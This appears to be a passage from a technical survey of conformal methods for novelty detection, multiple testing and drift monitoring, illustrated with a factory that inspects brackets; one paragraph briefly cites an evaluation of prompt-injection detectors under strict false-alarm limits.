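The standard label sets described earlier use p(y|x), which helps explain why they are poor at detecting novel inputs. Fern and colleagues proposed keeping these sets but running a separate novelty test first. *Conformal inference for reliable single cell RNA-seq annotation* combines a calibrated anomaly detector with label sets of this kind to identify cell types. If the detector wrongly rejects up to 5% of cells of known types and the label set misses the true type up to 5% of the time, together these errors can affect up to 10% of such cells.

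### A classifier that can decline to answer

Hechtlinger and colleagues built their classifier directly on p(x|y). They used ImageNet, a collection of more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and took a pretrained network without its last layer to turn each photograph into 2,048 numbers. For each category, they estimated a density from that category's training images alone and set a threshold using held-out images. (Their formula for the threshold is the shortcut without the n + 1 correction, so coverage can fall slightly short of 1 − α.)

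The categories are independent, so one can add or remove a category without refitting the rest. This independence somewhat reduces accuracy. Choosing the category with the highest density was right for 72.1% of the validation images, compared with 79% for the original network.

The classifier returned an empty set for all 100 images of random noise, even at α = 1%, meaning it placed none of them in any of the 1,000 categories. It also returned an empty set for all 11 Jackson Pollock paintings tested, while a standard network assigned 7 of them to a category such as "ant" or "spider web" with a probability above 0.5.

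But the test on the paintings used α = 50%, which allows the method to omit the true label for half of all genuine images. A famous photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston, which belongs to no ImageNet category, got an empty set with α as low as 55%. When the sets contained the true label half the time, they averaged 2.7 labels, and about a quarter were empty. The result on noise is impressive, but the other two results provide little evidence about detection at the levels a factory would use.

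### Learning from unlabelled inputs

Estimating each class's density separately also ignores what distinguishes the classes. Guan and Tibshirani (2022), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, treat the choice of score as an optimization problem. They look for sets that keep the true label with probability at least 1 − α in every class and are otherwise as small as possible on average, where a function μ(x) decides how much each region of inputs counts. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best sets contain the classes for which

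$$v_k(x) = \frac{f_k(x)}{\mu(x)}$$

is high enough, where fₖ is the density of class k.

If μ is constant, vₖ is the density score. If μ is the density of the training data, vₖ ranks inputs in the same order as p(y|x). Guan and Tibshirani set μ to the density of the inputs the system actually receives, since small sets matter on those inputs. They call the method BCOPS, for balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets.

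The factory would collect a week of unlabelled photographs from the belt and train a classifier to tell known small brackets from these photographs. If some of the photographs show gloves, the classifier can learn that gloves never appear among the known small brackets, so gloves get a low value of v for "small". The same happens for the other sizes.

To keep the guarantee, BCOPS splits the labelled and unlabelled photographs into two halves. It trains the classifiers on one half, uses them to rank the unlabelled photographs in the other half against the labelled ones there, then repeats this with the halves swapped.

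Guan and Tibshirani compared the three choices of μ in a simulation with ten measurements per input. The two known classes differed only in the first measurement, and the outliers differed from them in the second. All three choices kept the true label 94% to 97% of the time, against a target of 95%.

| Score for class k | Outliers given an empty set | Known inputs given exactly the right label |
|---|---|---|
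| Density of the class | 46% | 57% |
| Density relative to the training data | 20% | 94% |
| Density relative to the incoming data (BCOPS) | 84% | 95% |

The score relative to the training data depended mostly on the first measurement, which separates the known classes, so it missed most of the outliers. The density score used all ten measurements, eight of which were pure noise, and it separated the known classes badly.

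However, in a test on all ten digits after training on only 0 to 5, the density score was worse than the score based on p(y|x) at rejecting the unseen digits. The features that separate the known digits also happened to distinguish the new ones. Although p(x|y) is the right quantity to use, it is hard to estimate in many dimensions, so a good estimate of p(y|x) can sometimes work better. BCOPS was the best at rejecting the unseen digits, but it was slightly less accurate on the known ones.

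In a preprint of the same paper, Guan and Tibshirani (2019) also tested BCOPS on computer network traffic. The training data contained normal connections and two kinds of attack, and about 3.5% of the test connections were attacks of other kinds. An ordinary random forest was almost perfect on the known classes but labelled more than half of the new attacks as normal. BCOPS left 97.3% of the new attacks unlabelled and correctly labelled 99.94% of the connections from the known classes.

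The class proportions may change and new classes may appear, but each known class must look the same as before. If the lighting at the factory changes, the guarantee fails for BCOPS too. BCOPS also needs a batch of incoming inputs, which isn't available when the first glove arrives. As future work, Guan and Tibshirani suggest a version for single inputs that sets μ to the training density or a floor c, whichever is larger. In the example with classes at −3 and 3, the training density at 20 is far below any sensible floor, so 20 would get an empty set.

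### Using every example in a forest

BCOPS sets aside half of its data for calibration. Han and colleagues' CSForest avoids this by using a random forest in which each tree trains on a random sample of the labelled and unlabelled inputs, treating the unlabelled ones as a separate class. To compare a new input with a known example of class k, it uses only the trees that trained on neither. As with leave-one-out calibration, a tournament argument proves that the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − 2α within each class. The actual rate was usually close to 1 − α.

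The experiments used three image collections and a set of chest X-rays. For each image collection, the model was trained on six of the ten categories and tested on all ten. For the X-rays, viral lung disease was the class missing from training. The figures below are the share of test inputs whose prediction set contained a wrong label, with α at 5%, and any label counts as wrong for an input from a new class.

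| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSForest | 9.1% | 26.6% | 0.0% | 56.6% |
| BCOPS | 23.7% | 38.1% | 0.1% | 57.6% |
| Density of each class | 89.0% | 66.6% | 4.8% | 72.8% |
| Classifier's confidence, p(y\|x) | 33.8% | 51.4% | 0.3% | 79.3% |

CIFAR-10 was too easy to reveal differences between the best methods, perhaps because the pretrained network that supplied the features already distinguished the ten categories. On the X-rays, even CSForest gave more than half of the images a wrong label.

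In a test where the proportions of the digits changed but no new digits appeared, CSForest included a wrong label in 29.1% of its sets, compared with 42.8% for the method based on the classifier's confidence and 55.6% for BCOPS. All three left out the true label less than 5% of the time, so the guarantee still held for each of them.

Even a very small test batch helped CSForest somewhat. With 200 training images of each digit from 0 to 5 and only five test images of each digit from 0 to 9, it returned an empty set for about 40% of the images of unseen digits (6 to 9).

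### New classes that are part of the population

A factory that makes custom brackets routinely receives new designs. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, in which old and new labels come from the same exchangeable population. An ordinary label set can't contain a label that nobody has seen, so its coverage can't exceed the probability that the next label is an old one. In one of the paper's examples, half of all future inputs have a new label, so sets meant to contain the true label 90% of the time do so at most 50% of the time.

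Their method adds a "joker" to the prediction set to stand for any unseen label, and removes it only when there is enough evidence against the hypothesis that the label is new. BCOPS, by contrast, assumes that an input may belong to a known class until a small p-value rules that out.

Xie and colleagues can therefore bound how often the method misses a new label, which the other methods in this section can't do, because every label in the data was new once and the data therefore contain evidence about how new labels arrive. The bound doesn't cover a glove, which isn't part of the population the data come from. It limits the joint probability that a label is new and the joker is missing, not the share of new labels that are missed. If 1% of orders are for new designs and the limit is 2%, the method could miss every new design and still satisfy the bound.

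### What an empty set can mean

A sound bracket can also get an empty set if it is a rare member of its class. Hechtlinger and colleagues saw this when they used their method to classify photographs of celebrities as male or female. At every level α they tried, the sets omitted the true label for about a fraction α of the photographs, and nearly all of those errors were empty sets. The photographs came from the same collection as the training images, so none was novel.

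When novel inputs are rare, most empty sets can be false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 photographs are novel and α is 5%, up to 495 of the other 9,900 may get an empty set. If 495 do, and the method also catches all 100 novel photographs, 83% of the empty sets will be false alarms. Reporting the largest class p-value along with the verdict helps, since 0.001 and 0.049 both give an empty set but 0.001 is much stronger evidence of novelty.

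With BCOPS, an empty set can also come from an overlap between classes. Guan and Tibshirani note that its score doesn't favour regions where several classes are dense, so an input there can receive no label even though it resembles more than one class. This is unlikely when α is small, because the method can then exclude only a small fraction of each class.

They also show how to estimate how many of the novel inputs got an empty set, without labelling any of the incoming data. Suppose that 580 of 10,000 photographs get an empty set, an estimated 9,900 of the 10,000 show known sizes, and 5% of labelled brackets get an empty set. Known sizes then account for about 495 of the 580 empty sets. The remaining 85 must come from the estimated 100 novel inputs, so the estimated detection rate is 85%.

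This estimate assumes that novel inputs stay out of the regions where known classes are most common. If the pile also contains 100 brackets with hairline cracks that don't affect the score, the method will count them as known. The estimated detection rate will still be about 85%, although the true rate is about 45%.

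## Testing many inputs and monitoring a stream

Suppose the factory photographs 10,000 brackets in a day, and 10 of the photographs show something novel, such as a crack or a glove. If α is 1% and the detection rate is 80%, the rule flags 8 of the 10 novel inputs and about 100 of the 9,990 sound brackets. About 93% of the 108 flagged photographs are therefore false alarms, even though the rule flags only about 1% of sound brackets, as guaranteed.

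The share of flags that are false depends heavily on how common novel inputs are. If a mould breaks and half of the day's brackets are cracked, the same rule will flag about 4,000 cracked brackets and 50 sound ones, so only about 1% of the flags will be false. The factory chooses α before it knows how many brackets will be cracked. To limit wasted inspections, it needs a threshold that adapts to the day's p-values.

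### Limiting the share of false flags

The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of in-distribution inputs among the flagged inputs, counted as zero when nothing is flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995) keeps this rate at or below a chosen target q. For a batch of m inputs, it works as follows.

1. Compute every input's p-value and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest p-value the limit kq/m.
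3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is within its limit, and flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values. If no p-value is within its limit, flag nothing.

Ten brackets have p-values of 0.004, 0.025, 0.028, 0.15, 0.22, 0.41, 0.50, 0.63, 0.78 and 0.91, and the target is 10%. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 0.10. The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure flags the first three brackets. This includes the second, even though its p-value of 0.025 exceeds its limit of 0.02.

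The limits come from an estimate of the share of flagged brackets that are false alarms. If the factory tests m brackets and flags every one with a p-value at or below t, it should expect at most mt false alarms. With ten brackets and t = 0.03, that is 0.3 false alarms, or a tenth of the three brackets flagged. The procedure uses the largest t for which this estimated share is at most q.

This takes a lot of calibration data when novel inputs are rare. To flag only 8 of 10,000 inputs at a 10% target, the procedure needs eight p-values of at most 8 × 0.1/10,000, or 0.00008. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the factory needs at least 12,499 calibration photographs. With exactly that many, each of the eight inputs must score higher than every calibration photograph.

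With 999 calibration photographs, the smallest p-value is 0.001, and the procedure flags nothing unless at least 100 inputs outscore the whole calibration set. On a day with 10 novel inputs, so many almost never do. Splitting the day into smaller batches doesn't help, because the requirement depends on the share of inputs flagged rather than their number.

### Many tests against one calibration set

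The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee is easiest to prove for independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because the factory ranks every input against the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain no unusual brackets, all of the day's p-values come out too low. Bates and colleagues calculated that the p-values of two in-distribution inputs have a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2) when scores don't tie.

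They also proved that, under this dependence, a higher p-value for one sound input never makes high p-values less likely for the other inputs. Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli had already shown that the procedure keeps its guarantee under this condition. Roughly, the dependence makes false flags cluster on the same days, which raises the average share of flags that are false by less than spreading them out would. On a day with no novel inputs, a single flag makes the list 100% false, and 90 more flags don't change that percentage.

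The bound is q times the share of inputs that are in-distribution, so the procedure is stricter than it needs to be when many inputs are novel. A correction by John Storey estimates the in-distribution share from the large p-values, which mostly belong to in-distribution inputs. If 260 of 1,000 inputs have p-values above 0.5, the estimate is 261/500, or 52%, and a factory aiming for 10% can run the procedure at 10%/0.52, or about 19%. Storey's correction can fail when p-values are positively dependent, but Bates and colleagues proved that it works for conformal p-values. The correction makes almost no difference when only 10 of a factory's 10,000 inputs are novel.

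These guarantees hold on average over calibration sets. The factory can get a bound for its own set by using calibration-conditional p-values, but with the Simes correction at 90% confidence, the smallest possible p-value is about 4.6/n, where n is the number of calibration photographs. Flagging just 8 inputs would then require about 57,600 calibration photographs.

### When small errors add up

Sometimes the question is whether a batch contains anything novel at all. Many slightly odd brackets might reveal a worn mould even if none of them is odd enough to flag. Fisher's combination test adds up the evidence from all m p-values:

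$$F = -2\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln p_j$$

If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, F follows a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, whose mean is 2m. The test raises an alarm if F exceeds the 95th percentile of this distribution.

Bates and colleagues showed that this fails for conformal p-values. With three new inputs for every calibration point, the chance of a false alarm approaches 20.5%, instead of 5%, as both numbers grow. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, it is at least 71.7%.

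Each pair of inputs has a correlation of only 1/(n + 2), but a batch of m inputs contains about m²/2 pairs, and their effects add up in F. With γ new inputs per calibration point, the variance of F is about 1 + γ times what the test assumes. At γ = 3, the standard deviation is twice what the test assumes, so the cutoff that should lie 1.64 standard deviations above the mean lies only 0.82 above it. With ten calibration points for every new input, the false-alarm rate would be about 5.8%, which most factories could tolerate.

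The correction divides the distance between F and its mean, 2m, by √(1 + γ), then compares the adjusted F with the usual cutoff. Dividing F itself by that factor makes the test far too cautious.

### A bound that survives a change of mind

The false discovery rate is an average, so even when the procedure meets its 10% target, 30% of the flags on one day could be false. The target also has to be fixed in advance. If an engineer starts at 5%, finds too few flags and raises the target until the list looks long enough, the guarantee no longer holds.

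*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems by bounding the actual share of false flags at every threshold at once. The method uses the fact that the joint distribution of in-distribution p-values depends only on n and m, so anyone can simulate it by drawing n + m random numbers between 0 and 1 and ranking the last m among the first n.

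For each simulated batch, they record how far the share of p-values at or below t rises above t, using the worst value of t after scaling for how much the share normally varies there. A high quantile of these records gives a curve G(t) that the whole simulated share stays under with the chosen probability, say 90%. With at least that probability, the real data then satisfy

$$\text{share of flags that are false at threshold } t \;\le\; \frac{m\,G(t)}{\text{number of inputs flagged at } t}$$

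for all t together, so the engineer can look at the results first and choose a threshold afterwards.

Two refinements tighten the bound on false flags. First, loosening the threshold can't add more false flags than total flags, so if at most 10 of 40 flags are false at one threshold and a looser one gives 45 flags, at most 15 of those are false. Second, the large p-values limit how many inputs can be in-distribution, which further lowers the number of possible false flags.

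Song and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 1,000 calibration points and 1,000 new inputs, a tenth of which were outliers. The bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs, above the target of 90%. In another experiment, they selected promising pairs of drugs and proteins, raising the Benjamini–Hochberg target in steps of 5 percentage points until they had selected at least 5% of the candidates. The actual share of false selections was higher than the final target but stayed below the new bound.

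They acknowledge that a bound covering every threshold can be loose at any single one, and that the method doesn't yet handle a shift between calibration and test data. The shape of the curve also matters a great deal for rare novelties. Their preferred curve is flat below t = 1%, so with 10,000 inputs the basic bound allows at least 100 false flags even at the strictest threshold. That is too loose to be useful for a list of 8, so the factory would need a curve that stays tight at much smaller thresholds.

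### Betting against exchangeability

The methods so far require the factory to collect a batch of p-values before it can set a threshold. The factory may also want to learn as early as possible that the stream of brackets has changed, for example because a mould is wearing out. One tool for this is the *conformal test martingale*, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains it as a game.

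A bettor starts with wealth of 1. Before each photograph, she chooses a betting function h, which is never negative and has an area of 1 between 0 and 1. When the p-value arrives, she multiplies her wealth by h(p). After t photographs, her wealth is

$$M_t = h_1(p_1)\, h_2(p_2) \cdots h_t(p_t)$$

If the stream is exchangeable, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier ones were. (This requires replacing the 1 in the numerator of the p-value with a random number between 0 and 1, and breaking any ties at random.) The average multiplier is then the area under h, which is 1, so no strategy can expect to make money. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, turns this into a bound on false alarms:

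$$P(M_t \ge 1/\delta \text{ for some } t) \le \delta$$

If the monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100, the chance that it ever raises a false one is at most 1%, no matter how long it runs or how often an engineer checks it.

The function 0.5p^(−0.5), for example, is a bet on small p-values. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies wealth by 5, so two in a row raise it from 1 to 25, and a third raises it to 125, which sets off the alarm. Wealth stays the same at a p-value of 0.25 and halves at a p-value of 1.

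Prinster and colleagues use a gentler bet, 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. It never loses more than half the wealth on a single p-value, but the wealth takes twelve p-values of 0.01 in a row to reach 100. Setting ε to 1 bets on large p-values, which can reveal problems that the ordinary check misses. If the camera freezes on a very typical bracket and keeps producing p-values of 0.9, the ordinary check accepts every photograph, but this bet increases the wealth by 40% each time.

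### Starting new bets

A single bet that runs from the first day reacts more slowly over time, because it loses wealth while nothing is wrong. The bet 0.5p^(−0.5) typically shrinks wealth by about 18% per ordinary photograph. After 1,000 ordinary photographs, the bettor would have about 10⁻⁸⁴ of the starting wealth left and would need roughly 120 p-values of 0.01 in a row to raise an alarm.

The solution is to start a new bet at every photograph. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives two ways to do this. In one, the stakes of all the bets add up to at most 1, and the factory raises an alarm when their combined wealth reaches 1/δ. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most δ. If the bet that starts at photograph k has a stake of 1/(k(k + 1)), a change after 1,000 photographs takes only about a dozen p-values of 0.01 to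 detect.

Alternatively, each new bet can have a stake of up to 1. False alarms will then happen eventually, but if the alarm level is γ, the average wait for the first one is at least γ photographs. A factory that photographs 10,000 brackets a day and can accept one false alarm a month would set γ to 300,000. Seven or eight p-values of 0.01 in a row would then be enough to raise an alarm.

None of these monitors replaces the check on single inputs. Ten gloves spread over 10,000 photographs would hardly affect the bettor's wealth, because she would lose far more on the ordinary photographs than she gained on the gloves.

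### What makes the game fair

For the game to be fair, each p-value must be independent of the earlier ones when nothing has changed. P-values computed from a fixed calibration set aren't independent, because they all depend on the same sample. If that sample happens to be unrepresentative, the p-values will be skewed in the same way for as long as it is used. A bettor who learns from past p-values will eventually profit from the skew and raise an alarm even though the brackets haven't changed.

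The standard method therefore adds each photograph to the calibration set after computing its p-value. Under exchangeability, the order of the first 1,000 scores does not help predict the next score's rank among them, so the p-values are independent.

However, a growing set also comes to include the changed brackets, which makes the change harder to detect. Suppose every bracket after the thousandth scores higher than all of the first thousand. The tenth of these new brackets gets a p-value of at most about 1%, but by the thousandth, p-values can be as high as 50%. The monitor has to raise its alarm before the new brackets make up much of the set.

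The first four versions of *WATCH* claimed that weighted conformal p-values are independent, but their assumptions were too weak to guarantee this. Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample with three observations, in which each p-value is uniformly distributed but the third depends on the second. Their corrected theorem allows a new observation to depend on which values came before it, but not on their order.

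An alarm also doesn't prove that anything bad has happened. If the factory uses one mould in the morning and another in the afternoon, the order of the photographs carries information, and a bettor can profit from it even though every bracket is sound.

### How much drift costs

When the distribution moves, the ordinary check loses its guarantee gradually. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the loss for prediction sets, and the same argument covers a check on inputs. If the inputs are independent,

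$$P(\text{a sound input is flagged}) \le \alpha + \frac{2}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of calibration input i and that of the new input. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If every dᵢ is 1%, a 1% false-alarm rate can rise to at most 3%. The increase adds to α instead of multiplying it, so a strict level can lose much more in relative terms than a loose one.

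Only the distances between scores matter, so drift in something that the score ignores costs nothing.

Their experiments used prediction intervals that should contain the true value 90% of the time. In simulations, intervals from ordinary conformal prediction contained it 83.5% of the time when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly twice, and 83.8% of the time when it drifted gradually. On records of electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, coverage was 85.2%, but it was 89.9% when they shuffled the same records into random order. Drift had raised the average error rate from 10% to around 15% or 16%, and errors were more frequent just after the abrupt changes.

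Drift can also lower the false-alarm rate. If a new lamp makes the factory's photographs cleaner, sound brackets will score lower and trigger fewer false alarms, but the old threshold will be too high and more cracked brackets may pass.

### Giving recent examples more weight

Barber and colleagues reduce the loss by giving older examples less weight. An example j steps old gets weight ρʲ, for some ρ slightly below 1, and the new input gets weight 1. The p-value uses the same weighted formula as for a convenience sample. Because these weights depend only on age, the usual guarantee still holds exactly if the data are exchangeable.

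With ρ = 0.99, coverage rose to 88.4% after the abrupt changes, 88.8% under gradual drift and 89.0% on the electricity data. Also giving recent data more weight when fitting the model brought all three to between 89% and 91%.

The weighting seriously limits a check on inputs, because the smallest possible p-value is about 1 − ρ, however many photographs the factory stores. At ρ = 0.99 this is 1%, the same as with 99 unweighted photographs. Reaching the 0.00008 needed to flag 8 of 10,000 inputs would require ρ to be at least 0.99992, and the weights would then hardly favour recent photographs.

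A larger ρ also gives less protection from drift. If the distribution moves by at most a distance ε per photograph, the false-alarm rate exceeds α by at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). For ε = 0.00001, this bound is 0.2 percentage points at ρ = 0.99 and 2 points at ρ = 0.999. If the distribution changed suddenly k photographs ago, the excess is at most ρᵏ. At ρ = 0.99, that bound takes about 500 photographs to fall below 1 percentage point. Barber and colleagues leave open how best to choose the weights.

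### Telling harmless shifts from harmful ones

Many shifts require no action. Prinster and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the patients become somewhat younger, the model may work as well as before or better, because its training data included many young patients and their risk is easier to predict. If they become much older than those in the training data, or a new microbe makes children especially ill, the predictions may fail. A standard martingale raises an alarm in all of these cases if the change shows up in its scores.

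*WATCH* runs two martingales side by side. One uses only the inputs and scores each by its distance to the nearest known examples. The main one uses the distance between the model's predictions and the true outcomes. When the input martingale detects a shift, a classifier learns to tell old inputs from new ones, and its output gives the weights that make the calibration set resemble the new inputs. The main martingale then tests whether the model's errors still look normal after this adjustment.

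| Input monitor | Main monitor | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Stays low | A harmless change in the mix of inputs |
| Rises | Raises an alarm | Inputs too far from the calibration data for reweighting to work |
| Stays low | Raises an alarm | A change in how outcomes depend on inputs |

They tested this on a survey of medical spending. After 500 of 3,000 observations, they shifted the mix of people in a way that kept coverage at or above its 90% target. The standard martingale still raised an alarm, while the weighted one adapted and did not. On CIFAR-10 photographs with altered brightness, the standard martingale raised an alarm even when the change was slight and more than half of the images were untouched. The weighted one raised an alarm only at the most severe level, with 30% of the images untouched.

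Adapting didn't noticeably slow the detection of harmful changes. On three datasets, *WATCH* raised an alarm an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations after a change in how outcomes depended on inputs. An existing method that tracks the error rate directly took 537, 603 and 803, with the same 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The advantage was much smaller when both methods only had to limit how often false alarms occurred. On bicycle rental data, the two then took almost equally long, at 156 and 154 observations.

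The false-alarm bound may not hold exactly after adaptation begins. At that point, *WATCH* stops adding new observations to the calibration set to save computation, so later p-values share one fixed set and are no longer exactly independent. The theorem about independent p-values therefore doesn't cover this case, though the bound is probably close to correct when the set is large.

The main monitor also needs true outcomes. If the factory measures some brackets with a gauge after the classifier has sorted them, it can use this monitor to track the classifier's errors. With photographs alone, it can use only the input monitor, which can show that the brackets look different but not whether the difference matters. Even with measurements, "harmless" means only that the classifier still gets the sizes right, and the brackets could still have other faults, such as being brittle.

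### Recalibrating without accepting the defects

Once the factory knows that a shift is harmless, it should recalibrate, or its inspectors will keep checking sound brackets flagged only because they look different. Replacing the old calibration set with the latest photographs from the belt assumes that the latest brackets are good. If the new set includes cracked brackets, the rule may miss most later brackets with the same kind of crack.

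Recalibrating only on photographs that the rule accepted repeats the mistake of filtering after collection. Each recalibration removes the most unusual 1% of the remaining photographs, including some of sound brackets that merely look odd, so the threshold keeps falling. After 10 rounds, the rule flags about 10% of sound brackets, and after 69 rounds it flags half of them.

It is better to draw a random sample of recent photographs, whether or not the rule flagged them, and have an inspector remove only the real defects. If checking the whole sample is too much work, the inspector can start with the highest-scoring photographs, as in Label-Trim.

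Another approach is to adjust α instead of the calibration set. Barber and colleagues describe a method by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès that compares the coverage achieved so far with the target, then raises or lowers α for the next prediction. With predictions, the true outcome shows whether each one was an error. If a factory lowered α whenever the rule flagged more than 1% of brackets, a broken mould that produced cracked brackets would make the check more lenient. The factory should count as errors only the flagged brackets that an inspector has found to be sound.

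A test that is recalibrated often can still miss slow deterioration. If a worn mould leaves cracks that are 0.1 mm longer each week, every week's brackets will resemble the previous week's, and an inspector who compares them only with recent ones may approve them all. After a year the cracks will be about 5 mm long, and the brackets' p-values will still be ordinary. To catch this, the factory can keep its original vetted photographs permanently and also test each new calibration set against them. Differences will often be harmless, but someone has to examine them before the new set replaces the old one.

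## Finding out whether novel inputs are caught

If the factory has only photographs of sound brackets, it can work out how often its rule stops a sound bracket, but not how often it lets a cracked one through. Suppose two factories make the same brackets and use the same score, calibration photographs and 1% level. One gets wide cracks, and its rule catches 95% of them, while the other gets hairline cracks, which barely affect the score, and its rule catches 1%. Both factories computed the same numbers when they set their thresholds, so the second could not have known from calibration that its rule would miss nearly all of its cracks.

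### Where novel inputs can hide

Every rule accepts some region of inputs, and at the 1% level that region has to contain about 99% of the good ones. If a source produces only novel inputs that fall inside the region, the rule never flags them. A better score changes the region's shape, but there is always some distribution of novel inputs that the rule misses completely. The only way to guarantee a detection rate above zero for every kind of novelty is to flag some inputs at random, and even then the guaranteed rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate.

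The rule reduces each photograph to one number and accepts every photograph whose number is low enough, including many that no sound bracket could produce. An input inside the region is therefore not always as good as a sound bracket. One example is the house numbers that a density model rated as more ordinary than animals and vehicles, and an optimiser that searches for accepted inputs may well find others.

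Novel inputs that only partly overlap with good ones can also be hard to catch. For any rule,

$$\text{detection rate} \;\le\; \text{false-alarm rate} + d$$

where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of good and novel photographs. If d is 10%, a rule with a 1% false-alarm rate catches at most 11% of the novel inputs. If the camera can't resolve hairline cracks, d is close to zero, and the factory needs a better camera rather than a better score.

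### What an algorithm can learn from good examples

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when an algorithm that trains only on labelled good examples can learn to detect novel inputs as well as possible. The algorithm sees n good examples and picks a classifier ĥₙ from a family H. Write D for a combination of good and novel inputs, and R_D(h) for the average loss of classifier h on that combination. Detection is learnable over a collection of such combinations if some algorithm satisfies

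$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[R_D(\hat h_n) - \inf_{h\in H} R_D(h)\Bigr] \le \varepsilon_n, \qquad \varepsilon_n \to 0$$

with the same sequence εₙ for every D in the collection. In other words, with enough good examples the algorithm gets close to the best classifier in the family, whichever novel inputs turn up.

They prove that this is impossible when the collection contains every combination, including those where good and novel inputs overlap. For example, two factories might both make sound brackets with widths spread evenly from 10 to 12 mm. Defective brackets are 11.5 to 12.5 mm wide in the first factory and 9.5 to 10.5 mm wide in the second. If the loss is the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, the best rule for the first factory flags everything above 11.5 mm. It flags 25% of sound brackets and misses no defects, for a loss of 12.5%. The best rule for the second factory flags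 everything below 10.5 mm and has the same loss. Training only on sound brackets can't show which rule to use, because they are identical in both factories. However many sound brackets an algorithm trains on, the loss of the rule it produces averages at least 25% across the two factories.

If good and novel inputs never overlap, a perfect rule exists, but an algorithm may still be unable to find it. For classifiers built from fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but there are so many possible photographs that meeting it offers little practical reassurance.

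Their more useful positive results restrict the collection further. They prove that when there are only finitely many possible good distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, roughly, a single classifier can come close to the best possible for every kind of novel input that could accompany the same good data. The two factories above fail this condition. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when the novel ones clearly differ from the good ones in content and style, and that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. They also prove impossibility results for AUROC in place of average loss, so switching to a measure without a threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

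In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue that existing theory is too pessimistic, given how well detection often works in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which roughly requires one sample size to be enough in every case, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the necessary size depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform definition. But a factory that doesn't know which case it is in may not know when it has collected enough photographs, and it still has to measure how many defects its own rule catches.

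### Measuring detection at the threshold in use

The direct test is to fix the threshold, run the rule on inputs known to be novel, and count how many it flags. Research papers more often report AUROC, which averages the detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%. The factory uses only one of those false-alarm rates, and the detection rate there can differ from the average.

Suppose one score puts 60% of novel inputs above every good input but can't distinguish the other 40% from good ones. Its AUROC is 80%, and at the 1% level it catches just over 60% of novel inputs. A second score gives good inputs a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and novel inputs the same distribution shifted up by 1.81. Its AUROC is 90%, but at the 1% level it catches only 30% of novel inputs.

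Another common measure, FPR@TPR95, is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the novel test inputs. It is about 88% for the first score and 43% for the second, so the second score looks better on this measure too, even though it catches half as many novel inputs as the first at the level the factory uses.

This happens with real detectors too. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tests detectors for prompt injections, which are adversarial instructions placed in text that a language model reads. Several had a high AUROC but performed poorly under strict limits on false alarms. The paper suggests that poorly calibrated probabilities may be the cause. It mentions temperature scaling, which divides a network's outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. In a detector with only two classes, temperature scaling leaves the order of the scores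 unchanged, so it can't raise the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Raising that rate requires a score that ranks more attacks above nearly all benign prompts.

### Choosing novelties for the test

The novel inputs used for testing should be of a different kind from any used to build or tune the score. If the factory tunes its score on cracks and tests it on other cracks, the test doesn't show whether the score detects gloves. Suppose the factory has photographs of cracks, gloves, wrong parts and a covered lens. It can build the score four times, leaving out a different kind each time, and test each version on the kind it left out. The lowest of the four detection rates is probably a better guide to how well the score will detect an unfamiliar fault than their average, because the average depends on how many easy faults the factory included.

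A small sample limits what a test can show. If the rule flags all ten gloves the factory tests, the factory can be 95% confident only that the rule catches at least 74% of gloves photographed in the same way.

Image benchmarks show how much the results depend on which novel images are chosen. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, evaluated 18 detectors from the OpenOOD benchmark. OpenOOD groups its novel images into "near" sets, which resemble the good images, and "far" sets, which don't. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors, in percent.

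| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbours (KNN) | 90.7 | 80.3 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance (MDS) | 86.7 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 74.9 |
| Simplified network activations (ASH) | 74.1 | 78.4 | 82.1 | 94.2 |
| Strongest feature component removed (RankFeat) | 76.3 | 62.2 | 58.6 | 39.0 |

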